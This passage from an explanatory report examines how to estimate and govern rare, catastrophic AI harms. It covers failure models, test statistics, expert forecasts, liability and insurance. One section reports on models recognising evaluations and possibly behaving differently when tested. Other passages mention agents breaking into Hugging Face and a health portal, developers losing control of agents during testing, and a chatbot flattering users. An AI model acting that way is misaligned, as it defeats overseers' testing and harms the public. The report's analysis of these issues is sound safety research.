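Many observers drew the opposite lesson from Tokyo. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. About 25 years later, there had been no attack on that scale. Perhaps they saw that a group could have the intention and the money but underestimated how hard the other conditions were to meet.

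### How protections fail together

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) explains accidents with a "Swiss cheese" model. Each protection, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown or a trained operator, is like a slice of cheese with holes in it. The holes keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident usually happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up.

Some holes come from active failures, which are mistakes or rule-breaking by the people operating the system. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses built in by designers and managers that may have no visible effect for years. In the Tempe crash, the operator's inattention was an active failure, while the inactive factory brakes and the one-second pause before emergency braking were latent conditions. Uber's cars had presumably made many safe trips with those weaknesses. Reason considers latent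 conditions the better target because people can find and fix them before an accident, whereas the exact form of the next mistake is hard to foresee.

If three independent protections each fail once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million. But protections often share a cause of failure. *Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives the example of three checks that keep surgeons from operating on the wrong part of the body. In an emergency, a hurried technician may mislabel the X-ray, the patient may be unconscious and unable to help mark the site, and the surgeon may not have time to read the record.

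Suppose that one operation in 1,000 is an emergency of this kind, and that each check fails half the time in such emergencies. All three then fail in about one operation in 8,000, roughly 125 times as often as the simple multiplication gives. Testing each check separately would barely reveal the problem, because each would still fail only about 1% of the time.

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that two or more small failures in a highly complex system can interact in ways that nobody anticipated and defeat the safeguards. If the system is also "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure quickly leads to others, the whole system may collapse. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are an unavoidable property of the system, even if they are very rare. He adds that new safeguards make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety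 system helped to cause the meltdown.

Reason focuses on the operators in the same disaster, who broke the plant's rules and switched off one safety system after another. He is also more hopeful about complex systems. The nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres that researchers studied did demanding work under time pressure, yet had almost no catastrophic failures over several years. Their staff constantly rehearsed for failures and looked for wider causes when something went wrong. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* likewise calls Perrow's theory unnecessarily pessimistic. But several years with few accidents do not refute the theory, because Perrow expects such accidents to be rare.

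The disagreement matters more for some AI dangers than for others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies chemical and biological attacks as linear, with a direct path from a capable model to the harm. A list of conditions that must all be met describes these attacks fairly well. Such a list is less useful for a tightly connected supply chain, where a small disruption can keep growing until the whole system breaks down, because the list may omit the combination of conditions that causes the breakdown.

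### Which conditions AI changes

AI most clearly affects skill. The trials with novices found large gains on written tasks and, at most, modest ones in the laboratory. These gains may help a secretive group more than an ordinary one. Aum's leaders had to choose between keeping their secret and recruiting people with the skills they lacked, and a group with a capable chatbot could partly avoid that choice. The chatbot would not necessarily improve the leaders' judgement, and it might even strengthen their fantasies if it tended to agree with its users, as plaintiffs say ChatGPT did.

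AI could preserve some of what an armed group's skilled engineers know, but not the ability they gained by practising. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe how the Islamic State's vehicle bombs became less deadly towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died.

AI may have more effect on whether people attempt mass murder than on whether they want to commit it, though chatbots could reinforce violent beliefs. Someone who has dismissed an attack as too difficult could change their mind after a chatbot turns it into a list of manageable tasks, even if the list is wrong. More people would then try, including many who would fail or get caught.

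A plotter still has to get the means for an attack without alerting sellers, neighbours or the police. AI can reduce the number of accomplices a plotter needs, which leaves fewer people who might report the plot. But a company that runs a chatbot can keep records of what the plotter asked. Carrying out an attack remains mostly physical work, except where software controls the weapon, as in a drone.

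Cyberattacks have few physical steps, and AI seems to have made the other steps easy enough for weak actors such as the undergraduates and the lone activist in Anthropic's cases.

AI can remove protections against accidents as well as add them. A company that replaces a human operator with an agent loses someone who might have noticed a problem. A second AI model can check the agent's work, but it may make the same mistake, as one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have done in the Mythos 5 break-in.

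### Linked conditions and repeated attempts

The estimate of 1 in 10,000 can be far too low if the four 10% chances are averages across very different people. Suppose that 1% of those who want mass harm are unusually able and have a 60% chance of meeting each condition, while the rest have a chance of about 9.5%. The average for each condition is still 10%, but the chance that a randomly chosen person meets all four is about 1 in 730, nearly 14 times the original estimate. The able 1% make up more than 90% of those who do.

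Links between conditions can also lower the risk, as in the case of Aum. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that a group's ideology can either help or hinder it in acquiring capabilities. Nobody knows which effect is stronger among people who might attempt mass killing, so multiplying population averages could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

A small chance of success also adds up over repeated attempts. A group with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. Danzig and colleagues see failures as a possible warning, and not only a comfort, because a group that keeps trying may eventually succeed.

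Repeated attempts are less dangerous if a failure can end the series. Suppose the police arrest the group after 30% of its failures. Its chance of success over up to ten attempts falls from 65% to 27%, even though each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. But some mistakes carry little risk of arrest. A plotter can correct an error in a written plan without anyone noticing, and AI makes such corrections faster.

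### When a clean record is the work of safeguards

Years without a disaster can mean that the danger is small or that safeguards are working. James Reason quotes a description of reliability as "a dynamic non-event". People keep a system safe by constantly adjusting to problems, but few others notice because nothing happens when they succeed.

Suppose a country suffers one mass-casualty attack every 50 years while its safeguards stop 99 out of 100 attempts that would otherwise succeed. Without those safeguards, it would suffer two attacks a year. Another country with no safeguards could have the same record because only one person had tried in 50 years. A government could not tell these two situations apart from the number of attacks alone, and it would make a grave mistake if it abolished the safeguards in the first country.

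It is hard to tell how much counterterrorism has reduced the number of severe attacks. Broekaert and Clarke point out that the United States and its allies built a worldwide counterterrorism system after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that no jihadist attack in the West has since come close to that scale. The system probably helped prevent one, but attacks that large might have been rare anyway.

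Failed attempts can help show whether severe events have been rare because safeguards prevent them or because few people try to cause them. If safeguards are the main reason, investigators should find more foiled plots, suspicious purchases and blocked requests than if hardly anyone were trying. The small number of recorded biological attacks suggests that lack of interest is part of the reason. But arrests and blocked requests don't show how many people gave up because they expected to get caught, and some attempts may have failed without anyone hearing of them.

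The record for AI is also short. Companies have filtered dangerous requests as the models improved, so the absence of an AI-enabled biological attack does not show what would happen if people could use today's models without filters.

### The preference for simple methods

Another reason to expect few elaborate attacks, even from people with the skill to attempt them, is that terrorists usually have easier ways to kill. Broekaert and Clarke cite Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent groups adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to obtain, simple to use and easy to hide. The man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 scouted the area with smart glasses, but his main weapon was a rented truck. Al-Qaeda experimented with chemical weapons, gave up after repeated failures, and adapted the bombing and hijacking methods it already knew.

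Broekaert and Clarke find that the Islamic State's supporters have so far used AI mainly for propaganda and translation. They expect AI to make the worst possible attacks more severe but to have only a moderate effect on more likely ones. This is a good reason not to assume that every new capability will lead to a new kind of attack. An attacker who can cause enough fear with a truck gains little from a weapon that takes years to develop and may never work.

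Terrorists' preference for simple methods protects people only while more destructive methods remain difficult. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, a terrorism researcher, admits he dismissed early warnings about drones because he imagined terrorists trying to copy the large aircraft that the US military flew. The Islamic State instead adapted small commercial drones, which were cheap and easy to use. AI could change terrorists' choices in the same way if it made a more destructive method simple enough to be a practical alternative to a truck attack.

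## Estimating the probability of events that have hardly ever happened

People usually estimate how often something happens by dividing the number of events by the number of chances they had to occur. If there have been no events, this gives an estimate of zero, which is hard to believe for a system that a billion people use. But having seen no events still limits how common they can be.

### What a clean record rules out

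If each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. At a failure rate of 3/n, the chance of a clean record is about 5%, and at any higher rate it is smaller. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a dangerous answer, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean tests.

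A short record with no events rules out very little. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and there is no known biological attack that depended on AI. If each year counts as one test, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% on the probability of such an attack in a given year. The reasons to think the danger is smaller come from other evidence, such as how rarely terrorists have tried biological weapons.

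The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system stays the same. Users ask for things that testers never thought of, and companies replace their models every few months.

### How far a car would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table shows how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to establish different claims about their safety record with 95% confidence. The first and third rows are Kalra and Paddock's examples, and the other two follow from their formulas.

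| What the test has to show | Miles | Time for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than humans', if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate 20% lower than humans' | About 5 billion | About 225 years |
| Death rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Rate of reported injuries no higher than humans', if nobody is hurt in the test | About 4 million | About two months |

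The distance in the last row is much shorter because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Accepting 50% confidence, as carmakers sometimes do for a component, would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million.

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first row. At the 2013 death rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just be convincing. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo also changed its software many times over those miles, so some of them are evidence about versions it no longer uses.

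A fleet of thousands drives the required miles much faster than Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars. But a company can build such a fleet only once its cars are allowed to carry the public, so it collects most of the evidence too late to inform the decision to allow them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone and would need other methods.

### Extrapolating from the worst results

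Most tests record only whether a model gave a dangerous answer. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a question would produce a dangerous answer, which they call the question's elicitation probability. They measured it by asking the same question many times or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model was to give one particular dangerous answer.

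Much of the danger usually comes from a few questions with unusually high elicitation probabilities. The method takes the ten highest values in a sample and extends their pattern to a larger one. It borrows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds, the assumed pattern is:

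−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten values. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. In this made-up example, it shrinks by a third each time:

| Number of questions | Chance of a bad answer to the worst question |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
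| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who tried 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see no harmful answers. By measuring how likely each question is to get a harmful answer, the developer could predict that someone among 100,000 users would find a question that gets one once in every 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's 2024 models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% in one comparison that used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

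Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer overconfident. The method, which fitted a curve to only the worst questions, underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer across a whole deployment. That chance can be high even when no single question is especially risky. If 100,000 questions each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

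The method assumes that future questions come from the same source as the sample. Attackers violate this assumption because they change their questions when the first ones fail. The forecast also relies on only ten values, which makes it sensitive to luck, and a small sample may not include values extreme enough to show the tail's shape. The longest extrapolations covered a factor of about 1,000, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses requires a factor of a million.

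A separate problem is that tests may not cover a new combination of circumstances. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks and a way to exchange messages. Testing single agents on tasks they could solve would have produced a smooth curve, with no sign of what hundreds of them would do together.

### Adding up the ways a system can fail

Engineers can estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened if the failures that would combine to cause it happen often. Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once every ten years, its backup generators fail to start one time in 100, and its batteries then fail one time in 100. The plant would lose all power about once in 100,000 years. Engineers can calculate this rate from records of each type of failure, even if no plant has ever lost all power.

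In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the sequences of events that could end in disaster, multiply the probabilities along each sequence and add the results. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme and then spread to nuclear power and the chemical industry. As with the chain of conditions for an attack, the estimate is too low if the failures share a cause that the analysts have missed.

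*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method does not transfer directly to AI. A power grid is made of parts with known failure rates, such as transformers and breakers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. A network's behaviour also changes with further training, and an AI system may fail in a way that nobody had listed. The paper compares assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

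In this version, assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

The broad bands reflect what assessors know, but multiplying them together increases the uncertainty. If an assessor knows each of four steps only to within a factor of ten in either direction, the product could be 10,000 times too high or too low. The errors will often partly cancel, but an estimate of 1 in 10,000 does little to establish how likely an event is if the true probability could easily be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The written assumptions may be more useful than the final number, because a critic can challenge a particular step and see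 how much the answer changes.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly breaks an argument into parts, but it states its main claims in words instead of numbers. It considers it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the developer's intentions, runs through a model's behaviour without the company's knowledge. Four further claims support this one, including claims about the company's experience with earlier models and its tests of current ones. Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if the same mistake would not undermine them all. Anthropic lists one possible mistake of this kind among its limitations, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

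### What 272 experts said

When researchers have no events to count and no parts to measure, they ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in a Delphi study, in which participants answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

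The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the results online, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each was to occur over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

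The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. Under these conditions, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are some of the results:

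| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

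The definition makes these numbers less startling, because a loss of $100 billion is far easier to reach than a million deaths. US regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by their standards a million deaths would be at least 100 times as bad. Someone who gave cyberattacks a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe may have been thinking mainly of financial losses. But an engineered disease that killed 900,000 people would not meet the threshold for deaths, although it would far exceed California's threshold of 50.

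It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 risks as if they were independent, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two risks. If each risk had a 10% chance, assuming independence would put the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 at 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn readers not to infer one.

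### Who the experts were and what they imagined

People who spend their careers on AI risk may do so because they already think the danger is large. Some participants in the Delphi study nominated themselves, and of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 20% completed the survey. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so the figure for each risk comes from the people most occupied with it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, and add that specialists in other fields have tended to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do. They chose specialists anyway because a generalist may not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart.

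The scenarios were vague, so "pragmatic mitigations" could mean a few more tests or strict international controls. The researchers deliberately kept the description short because they worried that a specific figure would sway the answers. The fall from 21% to 12% therefore shows that experts expect mitigation to help, but it doesn't show which measures they had in mind. The largest falls were among risks that started high, perhaps partly because they had more room to fall.

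Nobody can check the experts' past accuracy on such questions, because there have been no AI catastrophes. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain hundreds of times a year can soon check whether it rains on about a tenth of those days, but the Delphi experts will have to wait until 2030 for a single result. If governments have acted by then, that result won't test the business-as-usual forecast, which assumes they haven't.

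Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would be only modest evidence against these risk estimates. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of occurring by then, the probability that none occurred would be 15%. If one underlying cause drove all 18, so that they happened together or not at all, that probability would be 90%, and the absence of a catastrophe would be almost no evidence against the estimates.

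### Other forecasts

Narrower questions have produced much lower estimates. Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a 0.3% chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, with or without AI. At that rate, the chance over five years would be about 1.5%, compared with the Delphi study's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Much of the gap may come from differences in the questions, because Parry and colleagues' question did not cover cyberattacks and set the financial threshold at $1 trillion, ten times the Delphi study's.

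In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters how AI would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. The estimate fell to 0.4% if that scenario also included safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

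Long-range forecasts of human extinction differ even more between groups. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament in which the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century was about 3%, while the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. Estimates from such tournaments of the chance of a disaster by 2030 that kills 800 million people ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

A few of these forecasters' intermediate predictions can already be compared with what happened. Parry and colleagues' forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most expected it to match the virologists only after 2030, but it had already done so when the results came out. Because these errors went in opposite directions, adjusting all expert forecasts the same way would not reliably correct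 them.

### When a model suspects a test

Counting failures and extrapolating from them both depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful if the model can tell the two apart. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists this as one of several signs that oversight is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

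A model's suspicion that it is being tested could make estimates of its failure rate too low. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, but misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. If it is suspicious in 96% of 10,000 tests, only the other 400 can show failures, and about four of them will. A tester who counts all 10,000 tests will report a failure rate of 4 in 10,000, which is 25 times too low. If none of the 400 tests shows a failure, the upper bound on the rate should be 3 in 400, not 3 in 10,000.

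A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's own measurements of this. Anthropic looks for signs of suspicion inside the model and checks whether they are connected to a choice it made. It found such a connection in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the company's results.

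Experiments have given mixed results on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, researchers altered models' internal signals to make them more or less aware of being in a test. This changed the models' behaviour on safety tasks, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing written statements that a model suspected a test had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

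Reading a model's output may not reveal whether it suspects a test, because a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely mentioned a possible test in its tasks, but treats that rate as a lower bound on their awareness for this reason. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much awareness of testing in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

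Researchers with access to a model's internals can sometimes reduce the difference between how it behaves in tests and in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. They knew what difference to look for because they had created it, but someone testing a new model would not know this.

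Models also make the opposite mistake of taking real situations for tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI found signs in 0.76% of its internal traffic from actual use that its models thought they were in a simulation. It also found that Anthropic's models made this mistake in their break-ins, and in AISI's own test, even when the evidence gave them no good reason to. So a developer can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model said the situation was not real, since it may say the same about a real one.

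## The argument that rare, severe harms need different safeguards

Companies usually deal with the harm their products do after release, by measuring what goes wrong, correcting it and compensating the people hurt. Many researchers and lawmakers accept this approach for most AI harms, but they want safeguards against events such as an engineered pandemic in place before anything goes wrong.

### How companies and courts handle common harms

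Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool that warned doctors when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes how the tool seemed accurate in internal checks but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Outside researchers could measure this because sepsis is common. They found more than 2,000 cases in less than a year of records from one hospital system. Epic later reworked the tool.

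Compensation can be just as routine. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount, the customer took the airline to a tribunal and won the money. Larger claims also go through legal channels but take longer. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office describes this as the first such suit by a state in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing the company over harm to its users.

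This approach doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong, and people get the benefits of a product while its makers improve it. The makers learn about its faults from harm to the first victims, though. Doctors presumably caught many of the sepsis cases that Epic's tool missed, but any patient who was treated late because of the tool was in effect a test subject.

The argument that rare, severe harms need something different has four premises:

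1. Nobody can learn by trial and error when the first error is intolerable.
2. Payment afterwards neither repairs the damage nor deters the company, because the loss can exceed everything the company owns.
3. Wrongly allowing something dangerous costs far more than wrongly refusing something harmless.
4. Prevention works at an acceptable price.

The first two are reasons not to wait for the harm, and the last two are reasons to think acting early would be better. Without the last two, the argument would show only that the world is in a bad position.

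### Learning without a disaster

Researchers needed many cases of sepsis to find out how badly Epic's prediction tool performed. An engineered pandemic might kill millions of people and give researchers only one case to study.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked this reasoning in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He called its ideal "trial without error" and thought it self-defeating, because people discover most dangers by trying things. A society that forbids every step that might go wrong stops learning which steps are dangerous. It also becomes poorer and less able to cope with dangers it failed to foresee.

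People can also learn from smaller events and older technologies. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give examples from computer security in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Worms, which are programs that spread themselves, once did billions of dollars of damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Companies responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Later, anyone could download, for free, programs that found software flaws far faster than any human. These programs mostly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

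These examples show that people can adapt to an alarming new capability without restricting it. But the worms mainly cost money, so defenders could be wrong several times without disastrous results. The record of nuclear power, where mistakes are more dangerous, is mixed. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which released little radiation, American power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share what they learned. No US power reactor has melted down since. The Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents happened later, in countries with other regulators and for different reasons.

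The premise is therefore too strong. People can learn about a disaster they have never had if somebody investigates the smaller events and acts on them in time. But companies have little commercial reason to publicise an incident that hurt nobody. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is true, other developers could not learn from most of those incidents.

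### When the loss is larger than the company

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared letting victims sue after harm occurs with setting rules beforehand as ways to make companies careful. Lawsuits have an advantage because companies usually know more than regulators about the risks of their own products and the cost of reducing them, and because courts have to act only when harm occurs. But a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, or may never be sued, and both possibilities favour rules.

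A company that cares only about money will value a precaution at:

value to the company = fall in the probability of harm × the smaller of the loss and the company's assets

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a company worth $50 billion can spend $1 billion a year to cut the annual chance of it from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution saves society an expected $5 billion a year, five times its cost. It saves the company only 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, so the company does better without it.

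A richer company has more reason to be careful because it has more to lose. But much of a technology company's value is the profit investors expect it to make, and a disaster could destroy that value before victims collected anything. TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant, was one of the world's largest power companies, and Japanese law put no limit on its liability. In 2016 the government estimated the cost of the accident at 21.5 trillion yen, about $190 billion. By then the state had taken control of TEPCO to keep it from collapsing.

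Companies can escape a lawsuit when nobody traces the harm to them. Tangermann (2026), in *It's Starting to Look Like Frontier AI Labs Will Be Taken Down*, writes that OpenAI's models got into an Australian government health care portal and that officials took months to hear of it. Tracing a pandemic to advice from a particular chatbot could be far harder. But harms short of catastrophe can also be hard to trace. If chatbots slightly raised the suicide rate, most of the affected families would never know they had a claim.

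Shavell concluded that governments should generally use both rules and lawsuits, with the balance depending on the activity. His analysis therefore supports adding rules for severe harms without abolishing lawsuits.

### What insurers are willing to cover

Insurance could restore some of the missing incentive. An insurer that expected to pay for a disaster would charge careless companies more, or require precautions before selling them a policy. But in 2025 and 2026, many insurers were trying to limit what they might owe.

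AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to claims arising from any use of AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard exclusions for generative AI, two of which remove cover for bodily injury and property damage. Insurers were filing to use them in July 2026, but nobody yet knew how many would do so. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most policies still did not mention AI. This leaves customers and insurers to argue after a loss about whether it is covered.

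Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning AI agent, but not a fault in a shared model that caused a thousand such losses at once. Insurers rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent, but customers who use the same model may suffer losses together. Chubb has therefore agreed to cover some AI incidents but not those that could affect many customers at the same time.

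The largest AI developers have the same difficulty. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage in California's law. According to EconoFact, insurers lack reliable data to predict large AI losses.

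Insurers are retreating from AI coverage only partly because they fear catastrophe. The lawsuits they cite include the Air Canada case and a claim of at least $110 million against Google over false statements about a company, and neither involved an injury. The retreat may also be temporary, since some insurers may prefer to charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to help a market for AI coverage develop. A market for losses of a few hundred million dollars would be useful, but it would still leave no one able to pay for the damage from a pandemic.

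### Paying for the disaster in advance

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages to deter AI disasters too large for any company to pay for. When an AI system causes minor harm in circumstances that could easily have led to a disaster, the court would add damages to reflect the larger risk. If one kind of failure produces 100 survivable incidents for every $1 trillion disaster, charging $10 billion per incident would make the company pay the full expected cost of the disaster before it happened.

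This is probably the best answer to the claim that liability cannot deter. It leaves companies free to choose their own precautions, which fits Shavell's point that they know their products best. But the court would have to know the ratio of incidents to disasters. If there were really 10,000 incidents per disaster, the right charge would be $100 million, a hundredth as much. Heinrich's critics showed that such ratios are unreliable even for ordinary workplaces. The charge also works only if smaller incidents happen before a disaster and someone finds out about them.

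California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, follows a partly similar logic, because it concerns what could happen next as well as the limited damage already done. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that interferes with rights the whole community shares. He argues that OpenAI endangered critical infrastructure and the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He also alleges that it misled people about its safety practices, which would violate California's unfair competition law. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

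OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found in its own models. The company says it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, too little to be a deterrent. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants, calculated at $1,250 per violation.

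The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order would be preventive, because it would bind OpenAI before any larger incident. But it would come after a break-in, apply to one company, and leave a judge to decide what safe testing involves. The suit therefore shows that courts can act before a catastrophe when a smaller incident comes first, but not that they could do so if the first incident were the catastrophe.

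### The price of refusing

Suppose a regulator, or a company's filter, has to allow or refuse something that will prove harmful with probability p. Wrongly allowing it costs L, and wrongly refusing it costs B, the benefit that people lose. Refusing is better on average when:

p × L > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + L)

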